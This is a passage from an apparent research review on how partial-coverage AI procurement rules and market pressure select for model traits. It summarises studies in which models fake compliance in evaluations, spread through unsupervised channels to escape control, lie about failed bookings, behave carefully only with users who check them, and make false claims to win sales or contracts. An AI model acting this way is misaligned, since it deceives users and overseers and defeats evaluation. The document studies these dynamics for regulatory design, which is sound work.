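Suppose first that every developer sells a single model to everybody. The growth factor for an overconfident model is then its average over the two segments, c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 + t). The trait declines when this average is below 1, which happens when coverage c is greater than t/(s + t). With these numbers the threshold is 25 percent. At 40 percent coverage the average is 0.94, and a trait that starts with half the market falls to 35 percent after ten rounds. At 10 percent coverage the average is 1.06, and the trait rises to 64 percent.

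A rule that covers a minority of demand can therefore remove a trait from the whole market, but only because the penalty here is three times the reward. If the penalty and reward were equal, the threshold for the share of demand covered would be 50 percent. A complete ban in the covered segment would lower it to 9 percent.

The sharp threshold comes from simple averaging across segments, which lets a segment count for less when the models in it do badly. Levene assumed instead that each habitat contributes a fixed share of the next generation, which fits a market where ministries need a certain number of chatbots whatever their quality. When nearly all models are overconfident, the few careful ones then do very well in the covered segment, because somebody has to serve those customers. Under this assumption, overconfident models take over below 17.5 percent coverage and disappear above 25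 percent. Both kinds survive between those values, and at 20 percent coverage two thirds of the models are overconfident. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra (1980), in *Polymorphism in a varied environment*, showed that this middle range is narrow unless the advantages on each side are large. A regulator would therefore reach similar conclusions under either assumption, except when coverage is close to the threshold.

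In the second case, developers sell one version in the covered segment and another outside it, and build each new version from the previous one in the same segment. Overconfidence then disappears from the covered segment and spreads outside it, however much of the market is covered. Karlin and McGregor (1972) described a biological equivalent in which different genes can take over in two niches that exchange no migrants, and a small flow of migrants leaves this pattern mostly intact.

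With 40 percent of the market covered and half the models overconfident at the start, the overall share of overconfident models first falls, reaching 43 percent by the sixth round, because the covered segment changes quickly. It then climbs, passing 50 percent in the seventeenth round and approaching 60 percent. Someone comparing the share before and after the rule would judge it a success in the sixth round and a failure in the seventeenth. Without the rule, the share would have reached 83 percent by the seventeenth round and kept rising towards 100. The rule's effect is proportional to its coverage, and there is no leakage, because overconfidence spreads outside the covered segment exactly as fast as it would have without the rule.

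The third case adds a flow of models between the segments. A contractor may build its product on an open-weight model whose maker never had a covered customer, or a developer may use distillation to copy a popular outside model. Suppose that in each round newcomers from outside replace a fraction m of the models in the covered segment, and that every newcomer is overconfident. The overconfident share of the covered segment then settles at m/s. If m is 0.06, that share is 20 percent. In each round the rule cuts it to about 15 percent, and the newcomers bring it back to 20. Once m reaches s, every model in the covered segment ends up overconfident.

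The table gives the share of the whole market that ends up overconfident in each case. Without a rule, the share would be 100 percent in every case.

| Coverage | One product for everybody | Separate product lines | Separate lines, with 6% replaced each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 84% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 36% |

When developers must sell the same product to all customers, a rule works best if it covers most of the market and worst if it covers little of it. At 10 or 20 percent coverage, developers that cannot sell separate versions follow the larger, unregulated market, and the rule has no lasting effect even on the customers it covers.

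The outcome in the third case depends on the strength of selection. LibreTexts' *The Interaction of Selection, Mutation, and Migration*, a textbook chapter that derives the m/s result, describes a grass that grows both on the waste from a zinc mine in North Wales and in the meadows beside it. Seed and pollen cross between the two, yet plants that cannot tolerate zinc are almost absent from the waste because the soil kills them. A regulator that cannot stop outside models from coming in can get a similar result with a rule that penalises the trait heavily, since doubling s reduces m/s as much as halving m does.

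The assumption that models flow only inward also makes the result more pessimistic. If 6 percent of the models in each segment come from the other segment in every round, the share of overconfident models settles at about 8 percent inside the rule and only 43 percent outside it. Careful models spread outward because selection against them in the uncovered segment is weak, at about 9 percent a round, compared with 30 percent against overconfident models under the rule. A proof in Bürger's survey shows that a system like this, with two types and two places, reaches the same balance from any starting mix. How often developers outside a rule build on models made for customers inside it therefore matters as much as how often developers inside build on models made for customers outside.

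The m/s formula applies to one trait at a time. *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* examined organisms that differ in many locally useful genes. When migration was low, local adaptation held up much better than the single-gene formula predicts, but it collapsed once migration passed a critical level. Migrants carry many locally harmful genes together, so selection removes whole sets of them before crossbreeding can separate them. An imported AI model that fails a purchasing rule on ten counts would likewise lose customers faster than one that fails on a single count. The covered segment has no such protection when a developer copies only one feature from an outside model.

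Developers can also choose which of the three cases applies. At 40 percent coverage, a developer with a careful model could add an overconfident version for the other 60 percent of demand, where it would gain 10 percent a round, or 6 percent of the whole market. It will do so if maintaining the second version costs less than that gain. At 80 percent coverage, the gain is only 2 percent of the whole market. Higher coverage therefore strengthens the penalty on a single product and also weakens the reason to split it. GSA's final clause has the opposite effect because it reserves custom versions for the government, which keeps the product lines separate.

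### How a safety floor can lower safety

The calculation above treats each AI product as the work of one developer, but usually one company makes a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a specific use, such as in hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relationship as a game and finds that a minimum safety standard applied only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

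The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the maker of the base model, for the specialist who adapts it, or for both. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue. The maker builds the base model to safety level B, and the specialist raises that to a final level S. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In a simple version, the maker adds safety B and the specialist raises it to a final level S. Revenue is 2S, split equally, and each company's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. The maker therefore earns S − B²/2 and the specialist earns S − (S − B)²/2. Without rules, an extra unit of safety brings either company 1 in revenue and costs it the amount it has already added. Each therefore stops after adding 1, so final safety is 2 and each earns 1.5.

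Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The product's safety was already 2, but the rule lowers it to 1.8. The maker knows that the specialist must now reach 1.8 even with an unsafe base model, so the maker adds no safety. The specialist supplies all of it at a cost of 1.62 and keeps a profit of 0.18, which is still better than walking away. The maker earns 1.8 instead of 1.5.

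A second floor of 0.8 on the maker reverses this. Doing the minimum would cost the maker 0.32 and leave it with 1.48. It earns 1.5 at its original level of 1, so it returns to that level and final safety goes back to 2. The second floor works by making the minimum slightly less profitable than the original level, even though it doesn't bind, since the maker chooses a level above it. The floor has to be above about 0.77 to have this effect. At 0.5, for example, the maker would earn 1.675 by doing the minimum.

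| Floor on maker / specialist | Maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None / 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 / 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.675 | 0.955 |
| 0.8 / 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 / 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.595 | 1.595 |

With these numbers, any floor between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, and safety falls most when the floor is just above 1.5. Floors below 1.5 change nothing. Floors above 2 raise safety, but the maker then contributes only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this type where both companies get part of the revenue, some floor below the unregulated safety level lowers safety.

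In the last row, stricter floors on both companies leave both better off. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the resulting revenue, so without a rule both invest less than would be best for the pair. Without the law, a promise to invest more would not be credible, because the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

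The same arithmetic shows how a rule could harm the uncovered segment. Suppose the maker supplies two such specialists, only one of which the rule covers, and receives half the revenue from each. A safer base model is now worth twice as much to the maker, so without rules the maker contributes 2 and both products reach 3. If the covered specialist faces a floor of 2.8, the maker does best by cutting its contribution to 1. The covered product falls to 2.8 and the uncovered one to 2. No customer has moved and no developer has avoided the rule, so a study that counted only customers and market shares would miss the harm.

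The result depends on buyers paying more for safety. The maker can only withdraw an investment it was already making, so in a market where safety earns nothing, the rule can do little to reduce that investment. The specialist in the game also has no other base model to choose. If several makers competed, a specialist facing the whole cost of compliance could switch to a rival with a safer base model, so the maker would be less able to cut its safety investment.

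Existing rules vary in how closely they resemble the game. California's companion chatbot law puts its duties on the chatbot's operator, as the harmful floor does in the game. But one of those duties is to remind users to take a break, which the maker of the base model would not have done anyway. Backfiring is more plausible for duties that both companies can help meet, such as making the model refuse dangerous requests.

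### Exemptions that change which models are open

Some rules let developers choose whether they are covered. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies the exemptions that laws such as the EU's AI Act give to open-source models. In the paper's model, the developer of a base AI model chooses how open to make it, from 0 (withholding it) to 1 (publishing everything without restrictions). The regulator sets how open it must be to count as open source, and a developer that falls below that threshold pays a penalty, which represents the cost of complying with the rules.

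Openness adds to the maker's profit by improving its reputation, making it easier for specialists to improve the model, and moving the cost of running it to the users. But the maker loses subscription and licence income, and must pay to document the model and manage the risks of releasing it, which costs more for higher-performing models. Without regulation, makers of high-performing models therefore tend to keep them closed, while makers of weaker ones often open them partly to attract specialists.

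A numerical example shows how an exemption adds to this difference. Suppose the maker's share of revenue is 0.5, the reputational gain is 0.2, the operating cost is 0.1, and the threshold is halfway along the openness scale. Moving from almost closed to half open lowers the maker's payoff by less than 0.01 if its model's performance is 0.1, but by about 0.55 if its performance is 1. A penalty of 0.01 is enough to make the maker of the weaker model open it to the threshold, but the maker of the stronger model pays the penalty and keeps it almost closed. Qiu and colleagues conclude more generally that a model's initial performance determines whether changing the penalty or the threshold affects how its maker releases it.

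An exemption can complicate comparisons between models covered by a rule and those outside it. If the exemption takes weaker models out of the rule's coverage, the models still covered will be more capable on average even if the rule improves nothing. A study would have to compare models of similar performance to separate the rule's effect from the exemption's.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that release costs rise with performance. A developer whose main aim is to weaken a rival, or whose government subsidises open models, might release a strong model anyway. The formal model also assumes that every developer can get the exemption, whereas the AI Act withholds it from models with systemic risk. The payoffs don't include safety, so the formal model can predict which developers will open their models but not whether the results will be safer.

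### A release that matters although nobody uses it

A language model can also affect a regulated market even if nobody there uses it. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) considered two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the terms of the bargaining, such as the number of rounds and whether the models can exchange messages, aiming to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible.

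In one example from Shapira and colleagues, four models are available. Under the fairest rule, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50, and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, which either of them may use. If the rule stayed the same, Alice would use the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to another rule, under which fairness is 0.990 and neither party chooses the new model. Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46. She gains from a model that nobody uses, because the possibility of its use led the regulator to change the rule. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

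The payoffs come from a benchmark of 80,100 simulated games between 13 language models. It was built to evaluate how such models behave in strategic interactions, not to demonstrate this effect. Shapira and colleagues recalculated the best strategies and the best rule for more than 50,000 possible releases. Releases often helped one party and harmed the other, and in some settings about three in ten of these cases were Poisoned Apples. The regulator's previous rule was no longer the best one after 43 to 53 percent of releases, depending on the setting.

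Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that sought fairness, the rate of the effect rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent. This happened because the regulator's best response to a release may be to ban a different model and also change the rule, so a release can influence policy in more ways. The rate eventually fell when the regulator could ban many models.

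These results assume a regulator that knows every payoff and immediately adopts whichever rule scores best. Real regulators take years to change a rule, so Alice would wait a long time for her reward, and other models would have appeared by then. Shapira and colleagues also treat releases as given and do not model a developer that plans one for this purpose. The rate at which good rules become outdated seems to be the part of the finding most likely to hold in practice. An open-weight release may still be a reason to review a rule even if few covered customers adopt it.

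### When careful agents win without a rule

A selection rule would be less necessary if users came to prefer careful AI on their own. Lewis-Sandy (2026) asks when this would happen in *The Two Genie Game*. In the game, a village has two genies. Westly always claims to have granted a wish and does whatever will leave the villager satisfied, like an AI agent trained only on user approval. Eastly considers the harm each wish would do to the villager and others, and may propose a change or refuse. Westly is more pleasant to deal with, but the wishes it grants harm the neighbours.

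The villagers compare experiences and sometimes switch to the genie that seems to be serving others better. Over time, they remember more and more of the harm Westly has done. Lewis-Sandy finds that, under certain conditions on how readily people pay attention to the community's experience, there is a critical level of adoption above which Eastly is overwhelmingly likely to win everybody and below which the village drifts back to Westly.

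This suggests that a rule with limited coverage could help a careful model keep spreading after the rule expired, if a government's purchases had lifted the model above the critical level. This is possible in the village because the careful genie becomes more appealing as more people use it and talk about it. It can't happen in the two-segment calculation, where the fitness of a trait outside the rule is fixed.

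The assumptions are demanding, however. Villagers must be able to recognise afterwards that a wish went wrong, and they must tell each other. The village also has a limited stock of resources that never recovers, and Eastly has to win before it runs out. The community can therefore be too large as well as too small, because a large population takes too long to cross the critical level. Size here means the number of people with independent information, so a million users who repeat the same few stories count as a small community.

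A firm that buys coding tools meets these conditions better than most users of companion apps. The firm finds out when the code fails, and its programmers talk to other programmers. Someone who confides in a companion app may never notice that its flattery has made things worse, and may not tell anybody about the conversations. Word of mouth is therefore least reliable in a part of the market that purchasing rules don't cover either.

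A win for the careful agent isn't always good, either. The agent may judge harm differently from the village, or ignore harm that appears only after many years. Lewis-Sandy shows that once everybody uses it, the village cannot switch away, even if it is now worse off. This lock-in follows from the model's assumption that people only switch to something others already use. In a real market, a new competitor could break the lock-in, but a rule that pushed every buyer towards one approved design would make such competitors rarer.

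### Penalties, evasion and the end of control

In the cases so far, an AI system could avoid a penalty only by losing the unwanted trait. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* adds two responses. It considers four types of AI system under human control. The first ignores human interests and is penalised when evaluators catch it. The second complies and gives up some growth. The third keeps its behaviour but spends resources to look compliant in tests ("display"), and the fourth spends resources to spread through channels that the controllers do not supervise ("escape"). Evaluators sometimes misjudge the first two types, so a compliant system sometimes gets a penalty too.

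In the paper's example, compliance reduces growth by 10 percent, display by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent, and evaluators make mistakes 10 percent of the time. The table compares each type's growth with that of an unpenalised system that has none of these reductions.

| Penalty for failing the evaluation | Ignores | Complies | Displays | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
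| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. If the penalty is weaker, ignoring the rule is more advantageous. Evaluators also penalise some compliant systems by mistake, so a penalty above this range makes faking compliance the safer strategy. The earlier advice that a heavy penalty can hold back a flow of outside models therefore holds only if the evaluators are accurate. If they made mistakes only 5 percent of the time, even the maximum penalty would favour compliance over faking it.

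Escape is the type that corresponds most closely to the uncovered segment. A developer that abandons its covered customers loses those sales, so the cost of escape is roughly the rule's coverage. In this example, if either display or escape costs less than about 11 percent, no penalty, however large, can make compliance the best strategy. On this rough reading, a rule that covers 5 percent of a developer's sales will drive it out of the covered segment if compliance reduces its growth by 10 percent everywhere. The developer could still stay by making a separate compliant version, if that were cheap enough.

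Display resembles the case of the vendor that could satisfy M-26-04 with good paperwork despite having an overconfident model. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* reaches a related conclusion for systems that design their own successors. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's success on top of its real ability, selection increases both ability and deception. The paper recommends allocating resources by objective performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. Objective measurement is easier for a trait like stating uncertainty than for ideological neutrality, because a tester can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

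The coevolution paper also predicts that once human control ends, the mix of systems moves towards whatever the remaining incentives favour, however successful the control was. Suppose aligned behaviour reduces growth by 5 percent per training cycle and people treat aligned and unaligned systems alike. If 90 percent of systems are aligned when control ends, 84 percent are aligned after ten cycles and 41 percent after fifty.

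Erosion is slower and may be incomplete if people go on favouring aligned systems in some other way. The paper's main example is repair after a shared failure that disables many systems at once. People can choose to restore the systems that have served them well, which makes good behaviour a kind of insurance. Through repair alone, the aligned share cannot exceed the probability of a failure divided by the cost of alignment. If failures occur in 2 percent of cycles and alignment costs 10 percent, the share is at most 20 percent. Rewards in normal times can support a larger share, and they produce full alignment if they cover its cost.

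In three simulations where targeted repair continued after control ended, at least 87 percent of behaviour was still aligned after fifty cycles. The share then fell towards long-run levels of 20 to 48 percent, and the median time to get close to them ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles. These times depend on unmeasured parameters and assume that selection acts only on existing types. A developer that removed a costly safeguard in its first release after a rule such as M-26-04 expired would cause the same decline in one cycle.

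## Experiments on what market rewards do to AI behaviour

The formal models assume that some customers reward an unwanted trait. Experiments can test that assumption because researchers can set the reward themselves and compare AI systems before and after. Most of these experiments reward something a business would want, such as sales, profit or low running costs, and then measure the systems' honesty or accuracy.

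### A market that charged for words

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published the simplest of these market experiments. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

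In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and the model created a replacement by rewriting that survivor's prompt with some variation. The replacement inherited nothing else. No agent knew the payment rules, got feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned to exploit the market.

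A neutral condition had no money. Two randomly chosen agents left each round, and the replacements descended from randomly chosen agents, so any change came from chance or from the rewriting. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost 500 | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
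| Each token costs 1 | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although that market neither rewarded nor penalised it. Under random removal, accuracy rose, possibly because a model that rewrites a prompt tends to add detail, though with only ten runs the rise could be chance. If the rise is real, rewriting also produced part of the gain in the accuracy market, and selection contributed closer to 27 points (the gap between 94 and 67 percent) than the full 57. The token market result is more secure, because selection lowered accuracy there even though rewriting, if anything, raised it.

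The payments explain why the change was so fast. A typical agent in the first round of the token market wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units, which would bankrupt it in about five rounds. Even the final average of 160 tokens cost more than an answer earned, so agents were still under pressure to write shorter answers when the experiment ended. In eight of the ten runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market told the agent to work step by step and double-check its calculations.

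### Correlated traits and single measures

Accuracy fell because agents used fewer tokens. Across the 1,751 agents that completed at least one task, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in token use therefore account, statistically, for about two thirds of the differences in accuracy (0.82 squared is 0.67). Language models are known to do better at hard arithmetic when they write out the steps, and an agent that saves tokens leaves the steps out.

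The correlation was nearly as high under random removal, at 0.78. It therefore came from the model, and selection only made use of it.

A rule that targets a single measure can do similar damage. A ministry that buys whichever chatbot is cheapest to run, without checking its answers, more or less recreates the token market. The uncertainty condition in M-26-04 could also fail if officials only counted warnings, because a model that attached a warning to every answer would score best without helping anyone.

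A correlation between traits can also help a regulator, because rewarding a trait that is easy to measure can improve one that is hard to measure. But the correlation may not last once money depends on it. If a regulator rewarded long answers as a sign of careful work, agents could pad their answers. The correlation may also change with the next model, so tests of a rule's side effects can go out of date. For example, a model that could multiply five-digit numbers without writing anything down would lose little accuracy in the token market.

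The obvious remedy is to price both accuracy and token use, which Pilgrim and colleagues suggest as a follow-up. On average, the final agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and made 84 fewer errors per hundred answers. As a rough forecast from these averages, if each token cost 1 unit, a fine above about 337 units per error would make the longer, more accurate answers more profitable.

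The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and it had no customers. Customers would notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten and stop using it. The finding is more relevant to work that customers rarely check, such as summaries of long documents.

### Sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, win votes for real congressional candidates, or attract likes for posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing messages, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. Each simulated person had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

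El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning retrains the model only on the messages that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does this too, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages, so that it can learn which parts of a pitch worked. The trained models then competed against the originals on new products, candidates and stories, while GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct.

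| Setting | Model and training | Wins against the original model | Share of messages with misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8% |
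| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell under both training methods. The paper's best-known figures are harder to interpret than they look because they pair results from different training methods or models. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

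The prompts told the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the story, but this helped only partly. Most messages complied before training, but training usually made violations more common. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the trained model's pitch said it was silicone, which was not in the product description. The test for disinformation was crude because it only flagged numbers that were missing from the source. It caught a death toll that had changed from 78 to 80, but would miss a false claim without numbers.

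The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, by 18 and 19 percent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The 38 human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). Deception probably did not cause this preference, because training added misrepresentation to only about three pitches in a thousand, far too few to explain a gain of six percentage points. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose with almost no gain in sales. Most of the deception looks like a by-product of training for sales, much as the errors in the token market were a by-product of short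 answers.

If a seller can drop the false claims and keep nearly all the extra sales, it loses little by complying with a rule against them, and rivals outside the rule gain little by making them. In the earlier calculation, a small reward outside the rule means a low coverage threshold.

El and Zou also ran into a private rule that covered only part of the market. OpenAI's service let them fine-tune GPT-4o mini for sales and social media but rejected the election job. They could still train the open-weight Qwen and Llama models to write campaign speeches.

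### Bidding for contracts and bargaining over rice

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had agents bid for contracts. In one of their 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can truthfully promise to meet both limits. GPT-4o plays both the client, which sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, which compares their statements with their true costs and skills. After a session, a bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions.

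All six models made false claims more often after the revision, even without permission to deceive. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained a false claim rose from 64 to 78 percent, and its win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent. For Qwen3-Max, the share rose from 52 to 68 percent and the win rate from 8 to 44 percent. Competition increased deception that was already common, since 84 to 94 percent of sessions had contained at least one falsehood before the revision.

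Ying and colleagues also told some agents not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under this advice. The paper presents this as a win for honesty that took more elaborate rhetoric. By the paper's own definitions, though, about 40 percent of these agents' turns still contained a falsehood. Gemini lied in fewer turns, but its false claims per session rose to more than five, compared with fewer than four for agents without the advice.

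The win rates deserve less weight than the counts of false claims, because the client had to choose one of the two bidders, yet in the initial single-proposal test the first and second bidders together won fewer than one contract in five. The experiment allowed only one revision, and no agent left the market or passed anything on to later agents, so it shows agents learning from competition, not selection among them. Clients never found out that a bidder had lied, so the bidders lacked the main reason a real contractor has to be careful.

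*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied training on profit alone. A buyer and a seller bargain over groceries such as a kilogram of rice, each with a private price limit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to capture as much as possible of the gap between the two limits. GPT-5.2 then rated its honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being helpful even against its own interest.

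Training for profit lowered the buyer's honesty by about 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72, although honesty was not part of the reward. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so buyers lost money. When the same model learned to play both roles against itself, fewer deals went through, and the two sides together lost up to 14 percent of the possible gains from trade.

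With five off-the-shelf models and no further training, however, the side that knew both limits usually misled the other, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, but still got less than half of the gains. This counts against the simple explanation that markets produce deception by rewarding it, because some deception is present before the market rewards it. More appears when a developer trains hard for profit. The training results come from one small model, with its written reasoning switched off, in games where the two sides never met again.

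### One model, two kinds of customer

Researchers already knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how much worse chatbots could become when trained on user ratings. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and retrained Llama-3-8B on them. Within a few iterations, the model told users that it had booked a flight when the booking tool had failed, and encouraged users who wanted to take drugs to do so. Larger Gemma models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

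Their most important result for selection rules came from therapy-like conversations in which most users rated good advice highly, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for approving of harmful plans. Even when that minority was 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The earlier calculation was based on the assumption that a developer's single product must be equally overconfident in both segments. A model that can tell its customers apart doesn't have to be. It could learn to be careful with civil servants who check its answers and flattering with people who don't. The developer wouldn't need to build a second version and might not even notice. The rule would then do nothing for customers outside it, however much of the market it covered, and a regulator who tested the model as a civil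 servant would see only the careful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues' tests of their own models support this concern. After the harmful training, scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often changed little, and they did not change at all when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the scores but barely reduced the harm. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

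This experiment comes closest to a market with two segments, but the segments differed in what users wanted rather than in the rules. The vulnerable users were also easy to recognise because their descriptions made them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed the most obvious cues. Nobody has shown that a commercial model can identify regulated customers as easily, but a government email address or an agency's standard instructions might be enough.

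### Making dishonesty cost sales

The experiments so far rewarded success and did not penalize deception. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested a rule against deception in a simulated online marketplace, where AI merchants write listings for real products. The merchants were told to be honest but were under pressure to win sales, and they made up features in 63 to 80 percent of cases. The platform cannot check whether a jacket is waterproof and has only customers' complaints to go on, some of which are mistaken.

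Yang and colleagues' rule lowers a merchant's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the rate of complaints, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The rule ignores complaints below τ, about 7.5 percent, since honest merchants get some as well. The middle term makes the penalty heavier for merchants with good reputations, because customers trust them and complain less. With λ at 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one at the bottom for the same excess of complaints. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. Under a flat penalty without the allowance, they kept 91 percent.

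The penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of merchants that made up features, but on its own it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. The merchants changed their behaviour when the researchers added a short note each time a merchant's reputation fell, suggesting that it reconsider whatever might have reduced its sales. With this note and a lasting memory of it, the share of made-up features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed ones. Without the memory, merchants started making up features again as soon as their reputation recovered.

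A penalty can therefore change which merchants succeed even if no merchant changes its behaviour. The relapse also fits the earlier prediction that good behaviour erodes once the pressure for it ends. But the rule covered the whole marketplace, so a merchant with a ruined reputation had no other platform to start again on. Yang and colleagues left to future work the study of reputations that follow merchants between platforms.

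### A test that varies coverage

The closest thing to an experiment on rules that cover only part of a market is about prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models ran firms that chose how much to produce, and total production set a single price for all of them. Without communicating, the models held back production and kept prices far above the competitive level. Deshpande and Jacobson then required a few of the largest firms to choose the most profitable output given how the market had just behaved. Collusion weakened, and prices could fall to the competitive level even though the rule did not bind the other firms.

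Partial coverage was enough there because every firm sold at the same price, so extra output from a regulated firm lowered what the others could charge. Honesty does not carry over between products in this way, since a truthful chatbot in a ministry does not make a companion app more truthful. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar market with fines for coordination, in which one firm was losing all its profit to penalties. Its oversight covers the whole market, and there is no unregulated market alongside it.

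No published experiment seems to vary how much of a market a rule covers while tracking an inherited trait in both the covered and uncovered parts. Pilgrim and colleagues' market would need only a few changes to do this. Tokens would cost 1 unit everywhere, and a wrong answer would cost 500 units only if the customer belonged to the covered segment. Coverage would range from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20. In each round, the two least profitable agents would leave, rather than those that went bankrupt, to keep turnover the same at every level of coverage.

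Each level would need at least three versions:

- In the first, every agent serves both segments with one prompt and cannot tell them apart. Using the averages from the original experiment, careful agents should win once coverage exceeds about 67 percent. Doubling the fine would halve that threshold.
- In the second, agents still serve both segments but know which one each customer belongs to. If they become careful only with covered customers, the threshold should disappear.
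- In the third, each segment has its own agents, and some replacements descend from agents in the other segment. Varying how often this happens would show how much copying it takes for careless prompts to overrun the covered segment, or for careful ones to spread beyond it.

If the strong claim is right, overall accuracy at partial coverage will be no higher than in the market without a rule. Ten runs per condition were too few to tell whether a rise from 38 to 67 percent was due to chance, so 30 would be safer. With 30 runs per condition, the experiment would need 270,000 answers, 18 times as many as the original but still a modest number for such short tasks.

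A test of leakage would also have to let customers change segments, and simulated customers may be poor at this. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with people from an earlier experiment with almost the same setup. In some conditions, the AI customers kept returning to sellers even though they would have earned more by staying out. Customers like these would rarely leave an approved product for a better one outside the rule, so the experiment would understate leakage. Using human participants who keep what they earn would make the test more reliable.

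## Evidence from the use of open-weight and foreign models

Simulated customers provide only indirect evidence of what real customers reward when no rule guides them. The use of open-weight models provides more direct evidence, because some companies have explained why they chose these models and hosting sites publish counts of downloads and modified copies. Many of the popular ones are also foreign, so they often fall outside American rules for two reasons.

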